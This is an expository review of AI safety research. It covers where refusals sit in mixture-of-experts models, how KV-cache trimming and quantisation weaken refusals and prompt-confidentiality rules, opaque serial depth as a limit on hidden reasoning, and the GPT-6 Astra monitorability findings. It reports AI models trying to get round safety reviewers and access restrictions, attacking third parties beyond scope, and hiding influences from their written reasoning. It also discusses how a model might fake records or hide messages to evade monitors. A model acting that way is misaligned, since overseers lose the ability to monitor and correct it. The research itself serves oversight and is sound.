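RASA assumes that routing statistics can identify the experts that matter for refusal. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) cast doubt on this assumption in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*. They intervened on the internal activity of GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral and OLMoE to measure how strongly refusals depend on different components.

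On average, intervening on one well-chosen expert had 78% of the effect of intervening on a whole layer. When the expert had to come from the layer where the whole-layer intervention worked best, the figure fell to 54%. Some of the signal that controls refusal therefore bypasses the experts.

Routing poorly predicted which experts had the most influence on refusal. Marbut and colleagues ranked experts by the difference in how often the router chose them for harmful and harmless prompts. Across nine combinations of model and system prompt, the correlation between this difference and an expert's effect on refusal ranged from −0.35 to 0.32. Experts with large differences affected refusal more than randomly chosen ones only in GPT-OSS. In Mixtral with a safety-related system prompt, the random experts had a larger effect on average.

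In Mixtral, intervening on a single expert in the fixed layer had 49% of the whole-layer effect without a system prompt but only 1% with a detailed safety prompt. Marbut and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward experts store refusals learned in training, while attention introduces refusals specified in the system prompt. They did not isolate attention to test this, and in OLMoE the system prompt made almost no difference to the single-expert result.

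Both teams studied OLMoE and Mixtral, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement. It comes mainly from what each team compared. Marbut and colleagues contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones, and they acknowledge that this may pick out experts that detect harm instead of those that produce a refusal. Liang and colleagues contrasted harmful requests that the model refused with disguised versions that it answered, which is closer to the point where refusal fails. They also counted every active expert, while Marbut and colleagues recorded only the router's first choice for each token, although GPT-OSS uses four experts and gives them nearly equal weight.

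Marbut and colleagues looked for the source of existing refusals, whereas RASA needs only to find experts that can learn new ones. When Liang and colleagues reset RASA's selected experts to their original values, harmless responses fell from 100% to 31%, but resetting the same number of random experts left them at 92%. This is weaker evidence than the gap suggests, because RASA trains only the router and the selected experts, so most of the random ones had never changed. The result locates the refusals that RASA added but reveals little about where the model's earlier refusals came from. Better support comes from a separate attribution method, whose chosen experts overlapped with RASA's about nine times as much as chance would predict.

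Research on refusal in language models in general is similarly divided. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) found that disabling a small set of attention heads could undermine a model's safety behaviour, unless training had spread that behaviour across more heads. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) places refusal mainly in the feed-forward layers. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings by proposing that attention carries the information that a request is harmful and the feed-forward layers turn that information into a refusal. If this also holds for mixture-of-experts models, routing problems would mostly affect the second step, and changes to attention could affect the first.

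### Instructions lost from trimmed caches

The best evidence on dropped tokens comes from models trained with full attention and later run with part of the KV cache deleted to save memory. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five deletion methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. The system prompts contained a rule to keep the prompt confidential, followed by an instruction about the answer, such as which language to use. The researchers deleted only cache entries for the system prompt, then measured how well the model followed the instruction and how much of the prompt it revealed when asked.

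With most methods, the models still largely followed the instruction about the answer after heavy trimming, but they soon broke the confidentiality rule. With extreme trimming, they revealed less again because too little of the prompt remained to repeat. When the team put the confidentiality rule last, the models quickly got worse at following the other instruction instead.

The main cause was that the methods deleted far more of one instruction than of the other. StreamingLLM, for example, keeps only the first few tokens and the most recent ones, so a rule near the start loses most of its text. Chen and colleagues then forced each method to trim both instructions by the same proportion. They scored the change as the average of the gain in instruction-following and the reduction in leakage, each on a scale from 0 to 1. StreamingLLM improved by about 0.2 on both models, but the other four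 methods improved by less than 0.05. Trimming both instructions equally doesn't help much if a method still deletes the words that carry an instruction's meaning.

Trimming the cache seems to weaken refusals less than it weakens such rules, at least in small models. *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B on 200 harmful requests, each placed after about 2,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Each prompt ran once with the full cache and once with a cache that kept only the first four tokens and the latest 30%.

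| Measure | Full cache | Trimmed cache |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, by keyword search | 98.0% | 80.5% |
| Refusals, by trained classifier | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy on mathematics questions | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The model still mostly refused, but without stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". Human readers agreed with the classifier in 53 of 56 cases where it and the keyword search disagreed. The keyword score fell by 20 points even without a system prompt, so losing the safety instructions in the system prompt can't fully explain the drop. The score did not fall when the irrelevant text was absent, or when the software used attention scores to choose which tokens to keep.

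The results were less reassuring on another set of 200 harmful requests, where the share that the classifier counted as refused fell from 97.0% to 92.5%. Studies of deliberate misuse also generally find that trimming the cache makes refusals easier to defeat. *AnchorKV* (2026) attributes part of this to methods that keep the tokens with the most attention. If the surrounding text receives more attention than the harmful words, these methods may delete the words that should trigger a refusal. *AnchorKV* therefore adds a measure of harmfulness to the rule for choosing which tokens to keep.

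### Refusals and low-precision caches

Software can also shrink the cache by storing each number with fewer bits. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested this on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026). They counted how many requests each model refused before the change but complied with after it, and compared this with perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text.

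At 4 bits per number, Mistral-7B lost 15% of its refusals, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90% of its refusals at 4 bits, and they had begun to collapse at 6. Even at 8 bits, it lost 30% with a common format in vLLM and 7% with a more precise format. Gemma-2-9B kept nearly all of its refusals at 3 bits but lost 92% at 2.

Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the geometry of the stored vectors. Refusal depends on a few low-energy directions, and rounding errors can overwhelm these without changing perplexity much, because perplexity reflects the average over all directions. Storing the most sensitive layers at higher precision, or rounding in smaller groups of numbers, recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals. DeepSeek-V4 also stores much of its cache at low precision, but the thresholds differ too much between models to predict its behavior from these results.

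### Models trained with sparse attention

Results from trimmed caches don't apply directly to models trained with sparsity, such as those using DSA or MSA. These methods delete nothing from the cache, and the rest of the model can adapt to the sparsity during training.

An indexer could miss a standing rule, such as one against giving medical advice, because the rule applies throughout a conversation, even where the recent text doesn't resemble it. Some designs always keep the opening tokens available, but LongCat Sparse Attention keeps only 16, which would cover about a sentence of the system prompt. DeepSeek-V4's compressed layers merge a rule's tokens before the request that tests the rule arrives. It is unknown whether any of this makes models follow rules less reliably, because there seem to be no measurements for these designs comparable to those on trimmed caches.

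### The missing paired comparison

No known study compares refusals, honesty or misaligned behaviour in a hybrid or sparse-attention model and a matched full-attention model. For hybrids, the closest to such a matched pair is Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 7B. Ai2 closely matched their data, tokenizer and training recipe so that differences would mostly reflect the architecture, but it compared how well the two models predict different kinds of token.

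There is some reason to expect behavioural differences. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* reports that Olmo 3's post-training recipe gave the hybrid better results on knowledge but worse results on extended reasoning. Its tentative explanation is that the hybrid learns differently when trained on stronger models' answers, which make up much of the post-training data. Refusals are also learned in post-training, so they might transfer differently too. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on written reasoning can damage a hybrid's recall of distant text, which may include an operator's rules.

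A first test would take little work, because *Olmo 3* (2025) already gives safety scores for the 7B model at several stages of post-training, and researchers could run the same tests on Olmo Hybrid. They would need to check the software first, because according to Interconnects, the hybrid's scores fall sharply without certain vLLM settings. However, the test would not compare linear attention with full attention, because the hybrid's linear layers replaced sliding-window layers.

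For sparse attention, DeepSeek's V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp are the closest released pair to a controlled comparison, but only V3.2-Exp had extra training. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one pretrained full-attention model on the same further data, converting one to DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA). Both copies would then get identical post-training, repeated with several random seeds to measure how much behaviour varies between runs of the same design.

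The tests should cover refusals of harmful and harmless requests, false statements, obedience to system prompts, and cheating in agent tasks. Researchers should run each test at several context lengths, with the operator's rule at the beginning, middle or end. DSA attends to every token when the prompt and answer together stay under 2,048 tokens, so a difference between the sparse and dense models at that length would come from training. If a difference appeared only in longer contexts, researchers could let the sparse model attend to every token and check whether the difference disappeared.

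Such an experiment would need more prompts than most of the studies above used. If both models refuse about 95% of harmful requests and their answers are treated as independent, the difference between their refusal rates has a standard error of about 2 percentage points with 200 prompts and about 0.7 with 2,000.

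## Calculating how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down

A model's architecture partly determines how much of its reasoning the model has to write out in its chain of thought, and researchers can estimate this effect before training.

### Why long reasoning has to appear as text

In a standard transformer, each layer passes its output up to the next. Attention also lets a token draw on earlier tokens, but only within the same layer. Layer 30, for example, reads the keys and values that layer 30 computed for earlier tokens. Information therefore moves upwards and towards later tokens, and can return from a late layer to an early one only through a written token. The top layer's output determines that token, which then enters the bottom layer at the next position.

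Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude from this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough chain of serial reasoning must pass through the chain of thought. For example, if each step of a 200-step calculation needs the previous result and takes at least one layer, a model with 60 layers can do at most 60 steps before it has to write something down.

The argument applies only to tasks that need long serial reasoning. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, but training could remove that habit. Even on hard tasks, the argument shows only that the text contains some information the model uses, and people may not be able to understand that information. In practice, pretraining on human writing leads models to use words in roughly their ordinary senses. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage that avoids detection,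 would require long serial reasoning, but they treat the question as open.

### Measuring the longest hidden path

Counting layers gives a rough idea of how much a model can do between written tokens, but different designs put different amounts of work into a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a more general measure, called opaque serial depth. The paper describes the model as a circuit of gates, each of which takes one or two numbers and produces one. It marks the points where people can read what passes through, such as the prompt and the written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the number of gates on the longest path that doesn't pass through a readable point.

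Gates that work in parallel don't add to the depth. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. A sum of n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up, so making a network wider adds very little depth.

Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest one. The definition also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a huge lookup table could replace any amount of reasoning. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is infeasible, so published figures are upper bounds, each based on one circuit that researchers worked out.

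Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, published its own version of the measure as a paper in November 2026. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow gates that compute any function of two 32-bit values, and circuits of up to 10²⁶ gates. Their main addition is a rule for which points count as readable:

- Pretraining must have taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point, such as text, code or images.
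- The output can contain only symbols whose meaning comes from that training, which excludes internal vectors and newly invented tokens.
- Developers must not have changed the model to treat the symbols as another kind of data, for example by training it to encode its internal vectors as long passages of text.

They also exclude any point that training treats as a continuous quantity, adjusting it slightly to suit the layers that come after it.

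Ordinary post-training doesn't change the depth, even if it makes the written reasoning illegible. A developer can therefore calculate the depth from the planned architecture, training recipe and deployment settings. The depth stays that of a single pass through the network even if the model writes for hours, summarises its own context or exchanges text messages with other agents.

The choice of which points count as readable can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. Some experimental models feed back a weighted mixture of several likely tokens instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count these mixtures as readable, because they consist of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model never encountered them in pretraining. For a model that takes 1,000 such steps, the two estimates of how much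 reasoning it can do without writing it down differ by a factor of 1,000.

### The formula and its terms

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the model's width, S is the number of tokens in the context, and the brackets mean rounding up. Most of the depth comes from sums that each layer has to do one after another:

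- Computing the queries, keys and values, combining the outputs of the heads, and applying the first feed-forward matrix each require a sum over d numbers, which gives 3⌈log₂ d⌉.
- The second feed-forward matrix sums over 4d numbers, which gives ⌈log₂ d⌉ + 2.
- The dot product of a query and a key sums over about 128 numbers, which gives 7.
- The weighted sum of the values covers S tokens, which gives ⌈log₂ S⌉.
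- Multiplications, exponentials, normalisation and other short operations add about 8.

The constant 17 is the sum of the 2, the 7 and the 8.

For the dense model in the first section, with 61 layers and a width of 7,168, the formula gives a depth of 61 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 5,429 with a context of a million tokens. At 4,096 tokens it gives 4,941, so making the context 244 times longer adds only 10%. Doubling the width would add 4 per layer, or 244 in total, while doubling the number of layers would double the depth.

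### A worked example

Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers. Attention covers a sliding window of 512 tokens in 22 of them and the whole context of up to 32,768 tokens in the other four. The table shows how Sheffield and colleagues count the depth of each kind of layer.

| Operation | Window layer | Global layer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing queries, keys and values | 10 | 10 |
| Dot products of queries and keys | 9 | 9 |
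| Scaling and exponential | 2 | 2 |
| Weighted sum of values | 10 | 16 |
| Rescaling the weights to sum to one | 1 | 1 |
| Combining the heads | 10 | 10 |
| Normalising and adding to the token's vector | 3 | 3 |
| Feed-forward network | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 73 | 79 |

The model's width is 1,152, so a sum over it would normally take 11 levels. It takes 10 because the model uses 16-bit numbers, and a gate with two 32-bit inputs can add four of them at once. Choosing the output token adds another 32, including 18 to find the highest score among 262,144 possible tokens. The total is

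22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

The two kinds of layer differ only in the weighted sum of values. Summing 512 values takes 9 levels, and summing 32,768 takes 15. If all 26 layers were global, the depth would be 2,086, so the windows reduce it by about 6%.

Learned selection, as in DeepSeek Sparse Attention, probably doesn't reduce depth and may add a little. It also shortens this sum, but the indexer first has to compare scores from across the context, and a result that depends on S numbers needs at least log₂ S levels of two-input gates.

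The totals depend heavily on the counting rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate 4,490 for the same model, because their circuit merges fewer operations and runs fewer of them in parallel. Their automatic calculator gives 5,728. Only figures produced under the same rules are comparable, so Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's.

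### How the efficient designs compare

Mixture of experts should have little effect on depth, because the experts run in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concluded that it likely lowers depth, having found a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B. But much of that gap comes from differences in layer count and context length. The mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and a context of 512 tokens, while Gemma had 48 layers and a context of 128,000 tokens.

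The same calculator later gave 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 13,750 for the larger, dense Gemma 4 31B. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) explains that the calculator counts a step that sorts tokens by expert and is later reversed. This sorting makes the software faster but adds nothing to the model's reasoning. A mixture-of-experts model can still be shallower than a dense one if its developer adds experts instead of layers.

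Linear attention raises depth more. Its state changes with every token, but the updates don't have to be computed one after another. Each update is a linear operation, and a circuit can combine linear operations in pairs, as it does when adding numbers, so a million updates take 20 rounds. In Mamba, a design related to linear attention, a round takes about two levels because the decay acts on each number separately. In Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, a round multiplies two matrices, which takes about 8 levels for 128 × 128 matrices. The straightforward circuit therefore needs roughly 160 levels per layer, compared with 20 for the weighted sum in full attention.

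Kimi K3 has more depth per layer than standard transformers for this reason. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning, but less concerning than if the same depth came from stacking more layers. The extra depth reflects some real capability, since a suitable delta-rule layer can track a long series of swaps that a standard transformer would probably have to write out. Still, the increase is far smaller than in older recurrent networks such as LSTMs. These apply a nonlinear function at every step, so the pairing shortcut doesn't work, and their depth grows in proportion to the length of the text.

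A looped transformer that repeats its whole stack k times has k times the depth, so looping 32 layers twice gives the same depth as 64 separate layers. But an operator may be able to increase the number of loops after training. Most published models use few loops. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an essay on reports about an OpenAI model, Ouro uses four loops and the 20-billion-parameter Loopie uses two, while the 3.5-billion-parameter model described earlier ran with up to 64.

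Sharing the KV cache between loops changes the calculation because depth then grows in proportion to the length of the text. Suppose a model makes ten passes per token but has cache space for only five, so the sixth pass overwrites what the first pass stored. On its first pass over the next token, the model reads results from the sixth pass over the previous one. Information has moved from a late pass to an early one without becoming text, and this can happen again at every token. The words the model writes in the meantime could be filler. This kind of sharing may have a drawback, as it did for Nanbeige.

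Other designs deliberately return hidden states to the first layer. In Coconut, a method from Meta, the model's final vector becomes its next input in place of a token. A thousand such steps multiply the depth by 1,000. A model that stores internal vectors in a permanent memory, reads them later and writes new ones has no fixed limit on its depth.

The table applies these rules to the 61-layer model at a million tokens.

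| Design | Effect on depth | Approximate result |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Baseline | 5,400 |
| Windows of 128 tokens in every layer | Slightly lower | 4,600 |
| Learned selection or mixture of experts | Little change | About 5,400 |
| Mamba or DeltaNet layers | Moderately higher | Depends on the share of such layers |
| Whole stack looped four times | Multiplied by 4 | 22,000 |
| Cache shared between loops | Grows with every token | No fixed value |
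| Hidden state fed back for 1,000 steps | Multiplied by 1,000 | 5.4 million |

### Why DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth for a model without DeltaNet layers, mostly for a harmless reason. A new kind of connection between its layers mixes several parallel streams of information using a small table of weights. To keep the mixing stable, each layer uses the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of such tables. Each run of the algorithm adds 100 to the depth, and each layer does two runs, so the 61 layers add 12,200.

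This procedure can't do any hidden reasoning, because each run works on just 16 numbers and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the high score to a flaw in their definition, which counts a trivial rescaling step the same as a step in a large matrix multiplication.

The rescaling may not explain the whole excess. Without it, the longest remaining path is 25% shorter, but the depth is still at least 9,000. The formula gives about 5,400 for a standard transformer of the same size. Ranking the indexer's scores could explain some of the remaining difference.

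Sheffield and colleagues suggest several remedies. A company could exclude such steps case by case, disclosing only how little computation they involve. With 256-bit gate inputs, the whole procedure could count as a single step, since its 16 numbers take up 512 bits. A better measure might weight each path by the amount of computation along it. Until one exists, a moderate difference in depth between two models is hard to interpret without checking its source. The distortion is still small compared with the thousandfold increase from feeding hidden states back.

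### DiffusionGemma

A high score can also result from states that look unreadable but turn out to be mostly readable. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma writes text in blocks of 256 tokens. It starts each block with random tokens, then revises the whole block in up to 48 steps. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens and a vector for each position. This vector is an average of the input vectors of all tokens, weighted by how likely the model considers each token.

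If these vectors count as opaque, the depth is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. It falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma model's depth, if they count as readable. The higher figure is for a run of all 48 steps, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors carry hidden information. When they kept only the tokens to which the model gave a probability above 3%, scores on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks didn't fall. They then examined these tokens on 800 user prompts. Even in the first steps, more than 85% matched or resembled a token at most ten positions away in the final text. The vectors mostly hold predictions of the text the model is about to produce.

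The final text can still omit a step. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate later terms, and then replaced it, so someone reading only the finished answer would not see it.

In tests, a monitor could infer DiffusionGemma's behaviour from its output about as well as it could infer Gemma 4's. However, the answers covered several blocks, which DiffusionGemma writes in order, like an ordinary model, so the tests may have missed problems within a block. Engels and colleagues also warn that the result may depend on this model's design and training, and that extensive reinforcement learning could make the vectors harder to read. Sheffield and colleagues still classify the model as deep, because they doubt that techniques for interpreting internal vectors can fully replace readable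 text. DiffusionGemma's high score justified inspecting its vectors, but would not have justified assuming that they were unreadable.

### How fast depth has grown

Depth has grown slowly in open models. Sheffield and colleagues find that it rises with roughly the fourth root of a model's active parameters. Under the Chinchilla rule, active parameters grow with the square root of training compute, so depth grows with the eighth root. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, which gives

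5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22

or a doubling about every three and a half years. If depth grew with the fourth root of compute instead, the rate would still be only about 1.5-fold a year.

No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. Running all of a model's layers twice is equivalent to three and a half years of growth in depth on the projected trend, and feeding hidden states back for 1,000 steps is equivalent to about 34 years.

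### Objections to the measure

One objection to arguments from limited depth is that even shallow circuits can do a great deal. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, has asked experts on circuit complexity about these arguments. They have so far agreed that a depth limit has to be very low to rule out much. Irving calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound".

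Fabien Roger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has used a much looser standard. Roger counts a model as relying mainly on text if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through readable words. Roger counts about 400 operations in one pass of GPT-3, so the standard would allow 250 passes without readable words. Redwood's formula gives GPT-3 a depth of about 8,000, so Roger's limit is around two million in Redwood's units. That is more than 100 times the depth of any open model that reasons in text.

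Theory doesn't settle which standard is better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve some problems that take only polynomial time, including a general form of planning. But these results concern problems whose size grows without limit. A plan to mislead an overseer might need only a few dozen steps, and current models already have depths in the thousands.

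The amount of hidden reasoning that would be dangerous may also be smaller than it seems. A model might only need to work out in one pass how to fake the record of its actions, rather than plan an entire escape, because faking the record could let it do further reasoning unobserved. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that twice GPT-4's depth isn't enough to devise a robust way of faking the record, but that ten or twenty times might be.

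The measure also doesn't account for post-training. Reinforcement learning can make written reasoning garbled or misleading without changing the model's depth. A shallow model trained on the outputs of a much deeper one could learn to hide messages in ordinary text, which it might not have learned on its own. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation so that developers can calculate the figure before training, and they recommend that companies disclose when they train on the outputs of deeper models.

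Finally, depth only limits how many steps a model could take in sequence. The trained model may not use those steps well, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Depth also doesn't measure how much computation happens in parallel. A group of agents that exchange internal vectors could do far more hidden computation than a single deep model without being much deeper. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest also tracking the total computation that AI systems can do together without exchanging readable text. They also favour directly testing what models can do without writing out their reasoning. These tests are closer to measuring the capability of concern, but they can't be run until a model exists, and the results depend on how well testers draw out the model's abilities and whether it tries to do well.

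## The case of GPT-6 Astra and its less readable reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. About two days earlier, the technology publication The Information had reported that part of the model's network uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. OpenAI's own tests then showed that Astra was harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The looping might have caused this decline, but OpenAI has not officially confirmed that Astra uses looping and has mostly attributed the decline to other things.

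### The report and OpenAI's reply

*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) collected the first reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. Other experts were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further.

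Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile and getting worse, but said this was "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He promised to share more about Astra's architecture later.

This reply puts a limit on depth but doesn't explain where the depth comes from. Raschka notes that OpenAI could have reached the same figure with twice as many ordinary layers, though he thinks some form of looping is highly likely. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which is close to an admission that the model uses it. But Raschka, writing after the release, still called the looping a rumour, and in November Sheffield and colleagues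 said only that reporting suggests it. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, an October article in Understanding AI, states as fact that OpenAI changed its architecture to let models think longer before each token.

Pachocki also did not say how OpenAI counts depth, or whether the figure covers one token or a whole answer. Those two depths could differ enormously if Astra's loops share a KV cache.

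Astra writes a chain of thought, and most of OpenAI's evidence comes from reading it. Some coverage gave the impression that looping replaces written reasoning. Kahn, for example, describes the final answer as a looped model's only output in natural language.

### What OpenAI and the UK government measured

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in monitorability. In the main tests, a second model monitors Astra by answering a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score depends on both the share of real cases the monitor catches and the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything.

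Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor saw only the chain of thought, and generally scored lower when the monitor also saw the model's actions. Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only actions and final answers, partly because its answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them.

Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long chains of the same length, but it remained in two others. In one of those two, extra information in a health question changed Astra's answers, but its written reasoning gave a justification that appeared not to depend on that information.

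OpenAI also measured controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about its own chain of thought. Each test pairs an ordinary question with a rule for the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. A high score is bad for oversight, because a model that can change its reasoning on request might also do so to mislead a monitor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own version of the test and found a change in the same direction. The table compares the two models on these measures and on some of OpenAI's alignment tests.

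| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys a rule about its reasoning, in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The same ability in AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Tries to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Tries to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Harmful side effects in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, when told when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
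| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

When OpenAI instructed the models to avoid detection, Astra avoided it more often than Sol, but OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. If that is right, the main risk for now is misbehaviour simple enough to need no written reasoning. AISI found Astra's raw reasoning more compressed and more often unclear than Sol's, though still generally understandable.

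The alignment results are mostly good, but some are weaker evidence than they look. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the simulated coding tasks by having a monitor judge the chain of thought, so a model whose reasoning reveals less could get fewer flags without behaving any better. The tests on refusals and warnings avoid this problem because they depend on what the model did. OpenAI built both tests after Astra's training finished, so it could not have trained the model on them.

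Another difficulty is that Astra recognises more often than Sol that it is being tested. In the coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

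One external result goes against the trend. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra completed an attack on a third party outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Such behaviour became rare when the instructions prohibited it more explicitly. Astra often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much that affected its actions.

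### What Astra can do without writing anything

Shorter reasoning matters more if the model can do hard work without any reasoning. AISI measured this ability with a time horizon for mathematics competition problems. It works like METR's 50% horizon for software tasks, except that the model has to answer immediately. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, 8.6 times Sol's 3.6 minutes. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high if similar problems were in its training data.

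OpenAI saw the same pattern in its own tests. With reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models, including tasks that require an immediate number, leaving no room to reason in the answer itself. OpenAI has no current plans to offer this mode to users, but the concern remains because Astra sometimes writes little or no reasoning even when it can.

An informal test that appeared online in September also suggests this. It gave models long chains of simple arithmetic on a few variables and asked only for the final value. Astra could handle chains about 4 times as long as Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and 7 times as long as GPT-4, measured by the number of steps at which each model succeeded half the time. Astra was later found to sometimes guess the result without doing every step. In new versions of the test designed to prevent this, it led all the other models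 by about a factor of three.

This experiment is some further evidence that Astra is unusual, since randomly generated problems can't have appeared in its training data. It is weak evidence about architecture, because one person ran it and the finished models it compares differ in size, data and training, and possibly in depth.

### Whether extra depth could explain the jump

We can check whether the reported depth is the right order of magnitude. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double its time horizon without written reasoning. The essay's author worked on the earlier study of such horizons that produced this estimate.

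Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best earlier models may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If Astra is twice as deep as GPT-4, it could then be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. The higher figure would require those predecessors to have had two thirds of GPT-4's depth. The estimate gives:

- Twice the depth is log(2)/log(1.3) ≈ 2.6 doublings, or a horizon about 6 times as long.
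- Three times the depth is log(3)/log(1.3) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or a horizon about 18 times as long.

AISI's 8.6-fold increase lies between the two, and would take about 2.3 times the depth. So extra depth could account for the whole jump.

But the calculation is uncertain. According to the essay, the experiments on open-weight models had several confounders, and the figure of 1.3 is tentative. If doubling the horizon took 1.5 times as many layers instead, a model with twice the depth would have a horizon only about 3.3 times as long. The estimate also applies to additional layers with their own weights, and repeating the same layers probably helps less. Finally, the calculation attributes the whole increase to depth and none of it to better training, although Astra is a stronger model than Sol in most respects.

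### Rival explanations

Raschka thinks general capability explains most of the change. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it writes less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Sol, uses about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and Raschka doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for using fewer tokens. This is a good explanation for shorter chains of thought, but it doesn't explain why Astra's reasoning stayed less informative at equal length in some tests, or why the model became so much better at controlling its reasoning.

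The timing of the rise in controllability favours OpenAI's view that architecture is not the main cause. At the same length of reasoning, GPT-5.5 Thinking obeyed the rule in 1.7% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. The odds of obeying rose 11-fold from GPT-5.5 to Sol and 8-fold from Sol to Astra. Most of the reported concern is about a change that arrived with Astra, but controllability had already begun to rise with Sol. This argument would fail if Sol was looped too, which outsiders can't rule out.

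Reinforcement learning is a more likely cause of that rise, though it would have to work differently than before. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, a March 2026 article, describes a study in which this kind of training cut controllability more than tenfold. In Astra, OpenAI found that controllability increased during reinforcement learning, and it is still investigating why. Training can also hide reasoning without making the network deeper. Sheffield and colleagues cite work on training a model to do in a single pass what would otherwise take several written steps.

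A fourth possibility is that OpenAI put pressure on the chain of thought, for example by rewarding reasoning that looked harmless. A model could then learn to leave out whatever lowered its score. OpenAI is fairly confident that it applied no significant direct pressure. Indirect pressure is harder to rule out, because long reasoning costs money and any reward for brevity favours shorter reasoning.

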